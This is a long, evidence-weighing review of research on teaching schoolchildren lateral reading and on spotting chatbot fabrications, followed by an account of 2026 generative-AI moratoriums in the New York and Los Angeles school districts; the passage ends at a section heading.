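
The best evidence that pupils can learn lateral reading in ordinary lessons comes from *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021). In spring 2019, teachers gave six 50-minute lessons over three months to 271 high-school pupils in government classes, while 228 pupils in matched classes had their usual government lessons. The schools were in Lincoln, Nebraska, according to an article by the programme's developers in The Akron Legal News.

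In one of the lessons, the teacher first demonstrates the wrong method by staying on a charity's website and commenting on what is there. The site has a .com address, a simple design and red donation buttons, which might make pupils suspicious. Pupils then search in groups for the charity and learn that it is the Against Malaria Foundation, which an independent evaluator rates as highly cost-effective. The second example is a health claim that might seem trustworthy because it was posted on Twitter by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. Pupils discover that American regulators have repeatedly warned him about illegal claims for his products.

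Wineburg and colleagues had tried an earlier version on 441 pupils on the West Coast. They concluded that they should teach fewer strategies and spend more of the time on lateral reading.

Before and after the lessons, pupils in both groups took a test with seven tasks. The two tests asked the same questions about different material. These were the tasks in the final test:

| What pupils saw | What a good answer recognised |
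|---|---|
| An article on young people's spending, "presented by" a bank | The bank has an interest in the subject |
| An unknown user's photo, said to show plants affected by the Fukushima nuclear disaster | Nothing shows where or when someone took it |
| A website about climate change | Fossil-fuel companies fund it |
| A government chart on the minimum wage and a graphic with no source | The chart is more trustworthy |
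| A Wikipedia entry on gun control and a page on a university's website | The Wikipedia entry is better, because the other page carries a gun lobby's material |
| An anonymous comment on school starting times | Nobody knows who wrote it or on what evidence |
| A locked Wikipedia page on George Washington | It is a reliable source |

The researchers list lateral reading as a tested skill only for the climate website. The overall score therefore measures several kinds of judgement, some of which pupils could exercise without leaving the page.

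Sawchuk's *A 'Good News' Story* (2020) reports that pupils who had the lessons gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, compared with just over half a point in the other classes. Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy* (2022) gives the gains as 71% and 25%. Together, these figures imply that pupils who had the lessons went from about 3.5 points to 6, so Stanford's own claim that their scores doubled is a little generous. Stanford also reports that these pupils still earned only half of the available points after the lessons, so many of them must have misjudged several of the seven tasks.

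By the same arithmetic, the comparison group started at only a little over 2 points, so the groups may not have started at the same level. But the gains in points come from a prepublication version of the study and the percentages from a later account, which could also explain the difference in starting scores.

Descriptions of the study differ on whether it was randomised. Andrews calls it a randomised experiment, while the paper's abstract mentions both a "matched/control design" and a "cluster-randomized" analysis. Sawchuk's account reconciles these descriptions: the researchers matched the district's six high schools in pairs and randomly assigned half of the schools to the new lessons. They randomised schools rather than individual pupils.

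The number of pupils makes this evidence look stronger than it is. If the researchers picked one school from each of three pairs to get the lessons, they could have divided the schools in only eight ways (2 × 2 × 2). If one school in each pair was improving faster anyway, there was a one-in-eight chance that all three of those schools got the lessons, which would then seem to work even if they had no effect. However, stable differences between schools are less of a problem, because the researchers tested pupils at the start and measured how much each group improved.

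The comparison classes had no lessons on judging sources, so the experiment is good evidence that five hours of this teaching are better than none, but it does not show that lateral reading is better than a well-taught alternative. The people who designed the lessons also ran the study, with money from Google's charitable arm. Sawchuk reports preliminary signs that Black pupils and pupils who did not speak English at home improved less than others.

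### What other studies add

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, studied a similar course with 2,278 pupils, including some in middle school. They found that pupils came to prefer lateral reading and used it more. Most pupils had no comparison group, but the researchers could compare the classes of 316 pupils with other classes taught by the same teachers.

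*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) is the most complete summary, combining 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. The 14 studies of lateral reading had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, the largest of the four approaches compared. An effect of that size means the average person who had the training would do better than about 71% of those who did not. But results varied a lot, and the researchers estimate that the effect in a new study could fall between −0.34 and 1.44.

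Across all four approaches, training improved how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged a source's credibility (0.29). For example, Breakstone and colleagues gave 87 American college students a course of four one-hour online modules, and asked them before and after it whether a climate website was trustworthy. The first time, only three students left the site to look elsewhere. The second time, 67 did, but 31 of those still trusted the site or rejected it for an irrelevant reason, leaving 36 who both looked elsewhere and reached a sound judgement. Some students, then, can learn to check other sites without learning how to use what they find. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the modules.

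*Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), published in the *American Educational Research Journal*, examines how pupils reason about sources and claims during lateral reading lessons.

Fendt and colleagues concluded that publication bias was unlikely to have distorted their results much, but one of their checks suggests otherwise. In that check, 51% of the results were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% of all the tests that researchers had run. Some disappointing results may therefore have gone unpublished, in which case the true effects are smaller than reported.

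Much less is known about primary-school children. Only eight of the 64 studies involved children rather than adolescents or adults, and the average age in the youngest sample was just under ten. Fendt and colleagues found no overall effect of age, but they cite an earlier review suggesting that such teaching may work less well in elementary schools because children's reflective thinking is still developing. Cyndy Scheibe, a psychologist who runs a media-literacy programme, told Sawchuk that schools should start in preschool and continue every year. That may be a good way to form habits, but six lessons that worked for 17-year-olds might need to be very different for seven-year-olds.

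### Checking an answer one claim at a time

One search about a website's publisher can help a pupil judge hundreds of pages, but knowing which company runs a chatbot is little help in judging whether a particular date it gives is correct. The pupil can still ask what the evidence is and what other sources say, but has to do so for each claim, because a fabricated detail can appear in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

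In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) describe a chatbot's account of the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. The chatbot stated that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldiers died in the battle. Wineburg and Ziv use the example to criticise the advice of Hal Abelson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that students should be wary of anything that "sounds fishy", because most people would find nothing odd about these details.

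A good question for practice is "Who created the first accurate world map?", which got different answers from Google's AI search when Common Sense Media repeated it. Suppose a chatbot replies that Gerardus Mercator created the first accurate world map in Antwerp in 1569, and that it helped sailors because a straight line on it follows a constant compass bearing. (This reply is made up for the example.) It contains at least four claims:

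| Claim | What a search would show |
|---|---|
| Mercator published a world map in 1569 | True |
| He made it in Antwerp | False: he was living in Duisburg, in what is now Germany |
| A straight line on it follows a constant compass bearing | True, and the reason he drew it as he did |
| It was the first accurate world map | Depends on what "accurate" means |

A pupil could check the first three claims with a library's page about the map or an encyclopedia entry on Mercator. The mistake about Antwerp would be easy to miss without a search, because Mercator was Flemish and Antwerp was a centre of printing. Whether the mistake matters depends on the homework, and a pupil writing about navigation could leave the city out.

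The last claim needs more thought. Mercator's map is accurate about compass directions but greatly enlarges land near the poles, so Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is some 14 times larger. A history of mapmaking would also mention earlier maps, such as the one Muhammad al-Idrisi made for the king of Sicily in 1154. If the pupil asks the chatbot again and it names al-Idrisi this time, the second answer doesn't show that the first was fabricated, because both depend on an unstated idea of accuracy. She could improve on both answers by writing that Mercator's map was accurate in one respect, compass directions.

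Caulfield's later advice, to ask a chatbot to weigh the evidence for and against a claim, is useful for this kind of claim. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, report that he has shown this can bring much better answers than asking for a simple one. The replies more often mention that experts disagree. A pupil who asked for the case against Mercator would probably learn about Greenland. The method seems less suited to the mistake about Antwerp, because a model that has the city wrong may give wrong evidence for it too. The reply would also be longer, with more claims for the pupil to check.

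### Lessons about chatbots

Both organisations behind the web lessons now have material on AI. The Digital Inquiry Group produced *AI Chatbot Claims* with iCivics, a civic education organisation. Pupils learn how chatbots produce information and then use lateral reading to investigate a chatbot's claims. Stanford University offers a one-hour lesson by Mah, *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, which also covers how to prompt an AI system for better information.

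Mah defines lateral reading as judging a source by comparing it with outside sources, whereas the fact-checkers in the original study mainly used outside sources to find out who ran a website. Mah's definition makes sense for chatbots, but the results from Nebraska may not apply to them, since pupils there practised investigating organisations and people. Fendt and colleagues likewise left out studies that taught only how to check claims. Most of the evidence for lateral reading is therefore about the first of the three questions, who is behind the information, while a pupil using a chatbot mainly needs the other two.

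The Digital Inquiry Group has also run a pilot study in which pupils used AI to search the internet. Asked to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, one pupil replied, "It touches on everything you could think of to ask." Another wrote that it "gave a detailed response". Wineburg and Ziv suspect that the chatbot's confident tone is partly to blame, but the two remarks they quote are about how much the answer covered. They give no figures for how common this reaction was. Still, students in the original study praised the College's website for much the same reason. One preferred it because it gave her more information about bullying.

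Wineburg and Ziv, who think schools are adopting AI too fast, are experimenting with teaching pupils to ask a chatbot for its sources and to steer it away from Reddit threads and random blog posts. Once a pupil has opened a source and found the claim in it, she can investigate that source laterally.

### Coaching people beside a wrong AI answer

Of the studies discussed here, only Bink and colleagues' tested lateral reading against AI answers that the researchers knew to be wrong. Their participants were 261 adults, aged 18 to 82, who had to answer a medical question such as whether traction helps lower back pain. (It does not.) The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three search pages:

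- ordinary search results
- the same kind of results with an AI summary on top, which gave the wrong answer to anyone who asked the medical question directly
- the wrong summary and the results, plus a chatbot that coached people in lateral reading and SIFT without giving them the answer

The coach did not significantly improve people's answers or lead them to search more. Many participants engaged with it seriously and reflected on how they judged information. But chatting took time away from looking at other pages, and some participants wanted a quick answer rather than more questions. People also tended to favour positive information, and news that a treatment works is more welcome than news that it doesn't.

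A chatbot that interrupts a short search to coach the user is very different from six lessons spread over three months. The whole study took participants only about seven minutes, and the chatbot could not see their searches or the pages they opened. The result gives reason to doubt that a school could match the benefit of the lessons by adding a coaching chatbot to a search page. It is much weaker evidence about pupils who have already practised lateral reading with a teacher and then get a wrong AI answer. A trial with such pupils would need to compare them with pupils who had not had the lessons, give both groups some true and some false AI answers, and record what they looked up.

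### Time, knowledge and lasting habits

Lateral reading is quick for websites because the reader can ignore most of the page, but it can take much longer for a chatbot's answer. The AI summaries that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each. At two minutes per claim, a pupil would need about 26 minutes to check one summary. Few pupils would do this, and if a teacher required it for every answer, they would probably learn to skip the exercise.

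A pupil can save time by checking only what she plans to use, starting with names, dates, figures and quotations. These are easy to search for, and they include the arbitrary facts that models are more likely to get wrong. If her essay depends on one surprising claim, she should check it even if she has to leave others unchecked. One reliable page is probably enough to check a broad statement that every textbook repeats.

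Checking also takes some knowledge of the subject. Fendt and colleagues cite a review suggesting that people may need basic prior knowledge to benefit from lessons on judging sources, and a pupil who has never heard of a map projection would struggle to see why Greenland matters. But knowledge alone wasn't enough for the historians, who knew a great deal about judging documents and still did far worse than the fact-checkers. Lateral reading partly makes up for missing knowledge because the reader can rely on people who know more. Pupils then need to know whom to rely on, which is why Edutopia advises teachers to build a list of dependable sources with their class.

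How long the habit lasts is less certain. The Nebraska pupils took their second test at the end of the term, when they had just spent three months on the subject and knew what kind of answer their teachers wanted. Their results show how well they could evaluate a page when asked, but not whether they will do it a year later, at home, with homework due the next day. Fendt and colleagues suggest that repeated practice may help, but courses of several sessions had only a slightly larger average effect than one-off training (0.46 compared with 0.38). Many of the courses were also much longer, so the extra hours seem to have brought only a modest benefit.

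Teachers can help pupils keep up the habit by using it in other subjects. Breakstone and colleagues put their modules into a nutrition course and used examples about food, but tested students on social and political websites. The students improved, so at least some of what they had learned carried over to a new subject.

### When the checking tools contain AI text

The fact-checkers in the original study relied on Google and Wikipedia. In 2017, a search led to pages that people had written. Today an AI summary may appear first on the results page. A pupil who checks a chatbot's claim against that summary is comparing one model's answer with another's, and the two may agree because both repeat the same mistake.

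The pupil can scroll past the summary or make it less likely to appear. Google shows one far more often for searches phrased as questions, so "Mercator 1569 map Duisburg" is a better search than "Where did Mercator make his map?" She can also go directly to an encyclopedia or a library. Wineburg and Ziv recommend having pupils compare AI answers with Wikipedia, where contributors must support claims with sources and a discussion page records their disagreements.

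AI text on ordinary websites, which seems to have caused some of the errors in the Washington Post's voter guides, is a harder problem because a pupil who opens a second such page might find the same mistake. Asking who is behind the information becomes useful again here, because a pupil who cannot tell whether AI wrote a page about Mercator can still find out whether it comes from a library, a museum or no identifiable publisher.

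### Doubting true information as well

Lessons about misinformation can make pupils distrust things that are true. The text about ChatGPT's limits seems to have had this effect on the Estonian pupils, who could not check other sources to settle their doubts.

Lateral reading should do less of this damage, since a pupil who doubts a true claim can look it up and find that it is true. The Nebraska lessons also taught pupils when to trust a source. The malaria charity looks amateurish but is reputable, so pupils who had learned only to look for warning signs would have misjudged it. Among the college students, the number who thought a request for donations made the climate website less trustworthy fell from five to one. The site was misleading, but asking for donations was a poor reason to distrust it.

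The test in Nebraska was not well suited to detecting excessive doubt. In four of its seven tasks, the right response was to question the source. In two others, pupils had to choose the better of two sources, and they had to recognise a single source as reliable in only one, which used the Wikipedia page on George Washington. A pupil who became suspicious of everything could have improved on more than half of the test, although having to explain some answers would have limited the gain.

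A better test would mix reliable and unreliable sources in equal numbers, as Fendt did in an earlier experiment with three of each. Researchers could then calculate d′ to see whether pupils had become better at telling the two apart or only more suspicious. A teacher can do something similar by giving a class ten claims from a chatbot, five true and five false, and marking pupils down for rejecting a true claim as well as for accepting a false one.

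## Lessons in which children look for a model's mistakes

A child who has never seen a chatbot get something wrong has little reason to check its answers, so some lessons start with the mistakes. Children watch a model fail at something they can judge for themselves. The aim is to make them more careful with answers they can't judge. Children clearly enjoy these lessons and can explain what went wrong, but there is much less evidence that the lessons help them spot a fabrication that looks right.

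### Puzzles that a six-year-old can mark

*AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Puzzlers, a web game built from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a public set of 800 visual puzzles meant for testing AI systems. Each puzzle has two or more pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The player works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the tallest bar turns blue and the shortest turns red.

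The puzzles need no outside knowledge. A child who has solved one can quickly see whether the model's grid is right, however confident its explanation sounds. When the question is about a Roman emperor, the child usually has only the model's confident text to judge by.

The game has 12 puzzles. In an early trial, about a hundred children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly 8 to 14 years old) found them slightly easy, rating their difficulty at 2.4 out of 5. The main study involved 21 children aged 6 to 11, who played in small groups with adults during two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp:

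1. The children solved puzzles themselves.
2. The adults asked whether AI could solve the puzzles quickly, and without help from people.
3. The children had GPT-4o try the same puzzles and explain its solutions.
4. In the second session, they typed hints for the model and watched what changed.

One group agreed that a puzzle was easy enough for the model to solve. Mara, 6, said that "AI kind of knows everything." The group burst out laughing when the model gave the wrong grid. Even children who could not yet read fluently spotted wrong grids quickly. Comparing the children with GPT-4o was a little unfair, because the game sent the model rows of numbers instead of coloured squares.

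The written explanations were harder to judge. A two-sentence explanation described keeping the corners of a grid white while making a teal frame around a white centre. Finn, 10, and Noa, 11, had both already solved the puzzle. Finn thought the explanation was right and only the drawing was wrong, but Noa noticed that a teal frame needs teal corners. According to the University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025), the explanations were often inaccurate even when the model solved the puzzle.

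Some of the children's theories about the mistakes were also wrong. When the model's second attempt came closer than the first, Finn suggested that "AI is learning", but the third attempt was worse. In another group, Juno, 7, clicked the button repeatedly and said, "Look, it changes every time." His partner Hana, 8, concluded that it "just keeps guessing", which is a fair description. Juno also called AI stupid, and a child who still believes that after the lesson may reject good answers along with bad ones.

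Dangol and colleagues filmed the sessions and analysed what the children said and did. They did not test the children before and after, had no comparison group, and did not examine whether the children became better at judging other AI answers. The children regularly helped adults design technology, so they were probably more willing than most to speak up. The study is good evidence that young children can find and discuss this kind of error, but it provides no evidence about what they do with a chatbot at home.

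### When the model solves the puzzles

Teachers can no longer rely on a model to fail. Dangol and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o3 was already better at ARC puzzles than GPT-4o, and by spring 2026 GPT-5.5 topped a leaderboard for visual puzzles. Since the game uses fairly easy puzzles from a public set, a current model will probably solve most of them. The lesson could then backfire, because children who see the model solve every puzzle may expect it to be right about history as well.

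Teachers could still use saved examples of GPT-4o's failures to show that a wrong answer can come with a confident explanation. Pupils might fairly object that newer models do better, so the teacher should say when the examples were recorded and add a recent mistake of another kind.

Pupils can also test a chatbot on something they know very well. Dangol and colleagues cite earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily spotted ChatGPT's errors. A teacher writing in the newsletter Takes & Typos had students test a chatbot on their favourite bands, television plots and old neighbourhoods. The students found a wrong school mascot and wrong names for a band's guitarist and bassist. The same class had just checked a chatbot's figures against government websites and news sources, and found that the US Department of Homeland Security's real budget was more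 than double the chatbot's figure.

This works because, as with the puzzles, the student already knows the answer. Small local details work best because models seldom get famous facts wrong. The teacher should still try the questions first and have some saved mistakes ready. Teachers can also use ready-made lessons, such as the 90-minute "Hallucination Detective" in AI for Education's *Introduction to AI for Students*, in which pupils from grade 7 upwards study a real case and then fact-check a chatbot.

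The Greek lessons in *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* used a less promising method. To show pupils aged 16 and 17 that GPT-4o could get answers wrong, the lessons, held in May 2024, had them ask it to write a five-question quiz and then answer it. But the quiz had to be on a school subject they found difficult, where they were least able to recognise a wrong answer. The mistakes would have been easier to see if the pupils had chosen a subject they knew well or marked the quiz with a textbook.

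Afterwards, 16 of the 45 pupils named doubtful accuracy as a drawback of the chatbot. Many said they would use it mainly for topics they already partly knew, but 13 still planned to learn new things from it without considering that it might be wrong. The quiz was one of six activities, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to either result.

### Chatbots that pupils build themselves

In *When AI Gets It Wrong*, a 2026 paper by Tian and colleagues, middle-school pupils looked for fabrications in chatbots they had made. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI, describes one called Dino Bot, which answered 2,734 when asked how many feathers a Velociraptor had. The program's checking tools helped pupils recognise that this was false, and they changed the bot's instructions to prevent more inventions.

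According to the summary, pupils who had these tools used confidence indicators and a fact-checker, while a comparison group relied more on intuition and outside searches. Knowledge of AI improved in both groups. The summary gives every headline gain as 0%, apparently because nobody filled in the template, so it doesn't show how large the improvements were or which group caught more errors.

The feather count is a good example for a class because pupils can doubt it without knowing the right answer, just by asking how anyone could have counted. Fossil arm bones have bumps where feathers were attached, but no known Velociraptor fossil preserves the whole plumage. Asking how anybody could know something is useful for spotting absurdly precise claims, but much less useful for spotting ordinary errors. It would not expose a false figure for the animal's length, for example, because scientists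 can estimate length from bones.

Ozturk and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Tian's, made sure pupils would encounter mistakes even with a good model. Their program rated each pupil's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, detail and consistency. If any rating was low, the program rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent but became false. Pupils could not switch this off, and the screen showed no sign of it. They could send a reply to a separate model for checking, or compare two models' answers side by side.

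By the end, pupils rated their own awareness of hallucinations about half a point higher on a five-point scale, but a higher self-rating does not show that they caught more errors.

Planting mistakes this way may also teach pupils the false lesson that careful instructions prevent fabrication, because the false replies stopped once the instructions were good enough. One middle-school pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to "always double-check information" and reported that it "helped a lot", partly because the words "double check the information" then appeared in the model's displayed reasoning. But a model can write that it is checking something without looking anything up. The pupil also could not have known whether the rule made the model somewhat more careful or just raised the rating and switched off the planted errors.

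A high-school pupil noticed that a chatbot set to be very confident and assertive was "stubborn" when corrected, but at medium settings it could change its answer. This helps when the pupil is right, but a chatbot that changes its answer easily may also accept a pupil's mistake, so its agreement is poor evidence that the correction was true.

The youngest children sometimes judged trustworthiness by what a character had done in a story. In the version for 7- to 9-year-olds, children turned a toy into a talking character. A teacher reported that one child could not trust a chatbot based on a class story because the character had eaten a whole picnic. Ozturk and colleagues suggest letting children compare a friendly chatbot that gives wrong answers with a cold one that gives right answers. This would be a useful exercise for this age group, though nobody knows yet whether it changes how children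 judge answers.

### Asking the same question five times

Juno's repeated clicking can be turned into a lesson that doesn't need puzzles or special software. It is a suggestion based on these studies, not a method that researchers have tested on children:

1. The teacher chooses a question on a topic for which the class has a good book.
2. The teacher asks it in five separate conversations, with web search and any memory feature off. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it works from, so it may just repeat them.
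3. Pupils underline each name, date, number and event, and mark whether the five answers agree. Different words for the same thing don't count as a disagreement.
4. Pupils say which details they would trust.
5. They look up every detail in the book, including those that never changed.

Suppose the class asks about the first famous fossil found by Mary Anning, the English collector. (The chatbot's answers here are made up.)

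| Detail | The five answers | The book |
|---|---|---|
| Where she lived | Lyme Regis, every time | Lyme Regis |
| What the fossil was | An ichthyosaur, every time | An ichthyosaur |
| What it sold for | £23, £20, £23, £50, not given | About £23 |
| Who found the skull | Mary, every time | Her brother Joseph; Mary found the rest of the skeleton later |

The prices show pupils that at least some of the answers must be wrong, although each sounded certain by itself, and that a detail can vary and still be right in some answers. The skull row is the most important because the chatbot gave the same false answer five times. Short accounts of Anning's life often leave Joseph out, and a model may have learned that version.

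Asking a model the same question five times exposes random guesses well, but it often misses mistakes the model learned in training. If a model has no information about when a village school opened and picks at random from 30 years, the chance of getting the same year five times is about 1 in 800,000 (1/30⁴). But if its training has led it to give one wrong year 90% of the time, the chance that all five answers give that year is 59% (0.9⁵). With web search on, the answers may also agree because they all come from the same faulty page.

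The double-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried also discarded some correct answers, so pupils should look up a detail that changes between answers before crossing it out. The teacher can also correct Finn's theory, since the fifth answer is no more likely to be right than the first.

### From visible mistakes to hidden ones

Being able to spot a wrong grid doesn't directly help a child spot an invented date, because the child has no correct date to compare it with. The expectation that a fluent answer can be wrong might carry over. Hearing false facts made young children check more in the zorpie game, though checking was much easier there. A model that fails one puzzle after another is also more like the maths feedback that was always wrong, which helped learners, than like a chatbot that is usually right.

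Pupils who aren't expecting mistakes can miss even absurd ones. Dangol and colleagues repeat a teacher's story from the New York Times in which eighth-graders researching prophets wrote down, without questioning it, that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts.

Expecting mistakes is only a first step. A research review described in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and acting on the result. Most studies had measured how much people relied on AI, and few had measured doubt or checking directly. Questionnaires have a similar limit. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* (Ragone, Buono and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that measures children's trust in an AI system after they use it. A lower score after a lesson could mean only that the children had become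 more suspicious, without getting better at checking answers.

Some evidence suggests that habits learned in one subject carry over to another. In a workshop studied by Clerc and colleagues, French pupils practised on tasks unrelated to the science problems they did two days later. On those problems, they accepted 52% of the vague questions suggested to them, compared with 67% in the untrained group, and scored about one point out of 20 higher on their final explanations. But they dealt mainly with incomplete answers. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, and the researchers did not measure this skill.

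The closest test of hidden errors is in *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, by Li, Liu and colleagues. In June 2025 they taught a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations to high-school students on an American summer course, 19 of whom agreed to take part in the research. Before and after the lesson, the students answered questions about recent news, such as whether Beyoncé had brought her tour to Chicago, and found ten links to support one side of a debate. They could use a chatbot, a search engine or both.

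| Students out of 19 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Described how choosing likely words can produce false statements | 3 | 18 |
| Accepted a chatbot's answer about the news without checking | 9 | 1 |
| Handed in at least one source that did not exist | 7 | 4 |

All 19 students had agreed before the course that models can be inaccurate, so general awareness had not been enough. After the lesson, nearly all of them checked the news answers, but the improvement with references was so small that it could have been due to chance. Three of the four students who still handed in non-existent sources had checked their news answers but did not apply the habit to this different kind of fabrication, although the two tasks were about half an hour of classwork apart.

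Effort probably explains part of this. Typing a question into a search engine is as easy as typing it into a chatbot, while checking ten links is tedious. Feedback may matter as much. The class went over the first set of news questions straight away, so students found out which answers were wrong, but nobody told them which of their links were broken. One student explained the switch to Google by writing, "Last time, LLM lied to me."

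Whether the students checked an answer also depended on its wording. They checked only three of the 16 answers that the chatbot stated plainly, but six of the ten that included a caveat about its limits or advice to check. Invented references usually come without such warnings.

The participants were motivated teenagers on an academic course, and there was no comparison group. The second test came directly after the lesson and had two news questions instead of four. The results may not hold for younger children or last until the next term. They do suggest that in a lesson that starts with puzzles, a teacher could also give pupils a few real references mixed with a few invented ones, have them trace each one, and tell them immediately which they got wrong.

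## School bans, open access and curriculum standards

Teachers who want pupils to catch a chatbot's mistakes need permission to use one in class. On 10 August 2026, Google began offering its Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom to school pupils of all ages. But on 2 September, it emerged that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, were barring most or all of their pupils from using generative AI at school. Generative AI creates text, images or other material on request, and includes both chatbots and AI search summaries.

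| | Google | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils affected | All ages, where the school already allows Gemini | Nearly 600,000, from age 2 to grade 8 (about 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What changed | Gemini tab in Classroom, on by default | No generative AI for these pupils; limited use in high school | No generative AI on the district's devices |
| Exceptions | Administrators can switch it off | Some pupils with disabilities or learning English | None reported for pupils |
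| How long | No end date | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year, during a review |

American school districts largely make these decisions themselves. In August, the US Department of Education wrote to schools that limits on devices are a local matter, K-12 Dive reported.

### Gemini beside the homework

Many teachers set and collect work on the website Google Classroom. Google (2026) announced that pupils could use the site's new Gemini tab to turn class materials into flashcards, quizzes and study guides, and could open "Learn with Gemini" from any assignment due soon.

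Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, writes that until August Gemini was turned on only for students aged 18 and over. That was true of the Classroom tab, but Google announced in 2025, in *New Gemini tools for students and educators*, that the separate Gemini app was open to students of all ages. The August change therefore mainly gave younger students access to Gemini within Classroom, alongside their homework.

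The tab is on by default, but pupils see it only if their school had already given them access to the Gemini app or the related Gemini Notebook. To switch the tab off only for under-18s, a school has to put those pupils in a separate group of accounts. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Jiang that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission." That criticism is fair for schools that had allowed the app without expecting it to appear beside every assignment, but it doesn't apply to schools that had kept Gemini off.

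Google gave detailed notice six days before the rollout, although it says it had announced the plan in June. Michael Martin, a high-school principal in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story.

Microsoft's Copilot, by comparison, is off by default for school pupils, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and Anthropic doesn't let minors use Claude. According to Jiang, Gemini is the only chatbot available to school pupils of all ages. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google removes the age barrier for Gemini study notebooks* that Google also opened Gemini's study notebooks to school accounts of any age on 22 September. The notebooks build a study plan from a pupil's notes and course materials, and administrators have to enable these too.

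Google argues that the Classroom version keeps Gemini grounded in course materials. That should reduce fabrication, since a model given the teacher's handout can rely less on what it learned in training. But it can still misread the handout, and Google's notice gives no error rates. Google does advise in the notice that "you should always review the outputs as AI can make mistakes", but this appears among instructions for administrators, and a seven-year-old making flashcards would have trouble following it.

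### New York's one-year moratorium

The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) sets out a moratorium on pupils' own use of generative AI, from the city's classes for two-year-olds through grade 8. Pupils with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their individual plans, and there are exceptions for pupils learning English. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work.

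The moratorium also covers AI built into other products. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would discontinue more than 38 previously allowed programs or disable their AI components. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said schools will stop using any product whose AI cannot be turned off (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

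High-school pupils may use AI under supervision in career courses or in one of five pilot programmes, which can include at most 50,000 pupils. The pilot tools are for tasks such as close reading and step-by-step maths practice, mostly for well under an hour a week. Mamdani stressed that none of them is a chatbot. Only Playlab's description mentions examining AI output, and it refers to bias and reasoning rather than facts.

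Every high-school pupil must also take two 45-minute lessons on AI a year. Kamar Samuels, the schools chancellor, said the lessons would address misinformation and overreliance. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the policy page for families, lists how AI works, privacy, bias and appropriate uses as topics, but not how to check an answer. Even if pupils spent all 90 minutes on checking answers, that would be less than a third of the time the Nebraska pupils spent on lessons about judging websites. One council member praised the city for "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8", but the policy page describes AI lessons only for high schools.

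A coalition that had asked for a two-year moratorium welcomed the decision to disable Gemini but objected to the exceptions and called the pilots "dangerous", according to K-12 Dive.

### A surprise in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles moratorium covers every grade. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators imposed it without a vote by the elected school board, in the spirit of the board's June decision to limit screen time. Board members learned of it at the first meeting of their new AI committee. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches to thank the district.

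Until then, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons on digital citizenship. Filtering software now blocks any site or app classed as an AI tool on the district's laptops, and a similar block covers tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The block also works on a pupil's own device while the pupil is signed in to a district profile, but pupils who sign out can use any AI tool for homework. The committee is due to recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the school year and next meets on 9 December.

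The Los Angeles and New York school districts had both restricted ChatGPT before their AI moratoriums. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that Los Angeles banned it in December 2022 and New York blocked it a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" it, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules.

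### How much false answers had to do with it

Fabrication was a minor reason in New York, and Los Angeles did not give it as a reason at all in its reported statements.

Mamdani and Samuels spoke mostly about children needing teachers and needing to work through hard problems themselves. "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning," Samuels said. They also mentioned privacy and technology companies' profit motives. In their prepared speeches, neither cited false answers as a reason for keeping AI from younger children. The policy page's definition of generative AI includes a warning that it "can produce inaccurate or biased information", but the page's stated reason for the moratorium is that the technology can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning.

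In Los Angeles, chief academic officer Pia Sadaqatmal called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decision. A spokesperson added that the restriction would stay in place while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards. LAUSD says its screen-time guidelines, which prompted the moratorium, are about learning, well-being and balancing digital and other work. Blume's article mentions that AI can produce wrong answers, but this is the reporter's explanation, not the district's.

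A district worried mainly about over-reliance would have reason to restrict even a chatbot that was always right, because pupils could copy its answers without learning anything. Lower error rates might therefore not persuade either district to lift its moratorium.

### The problem of Google Search

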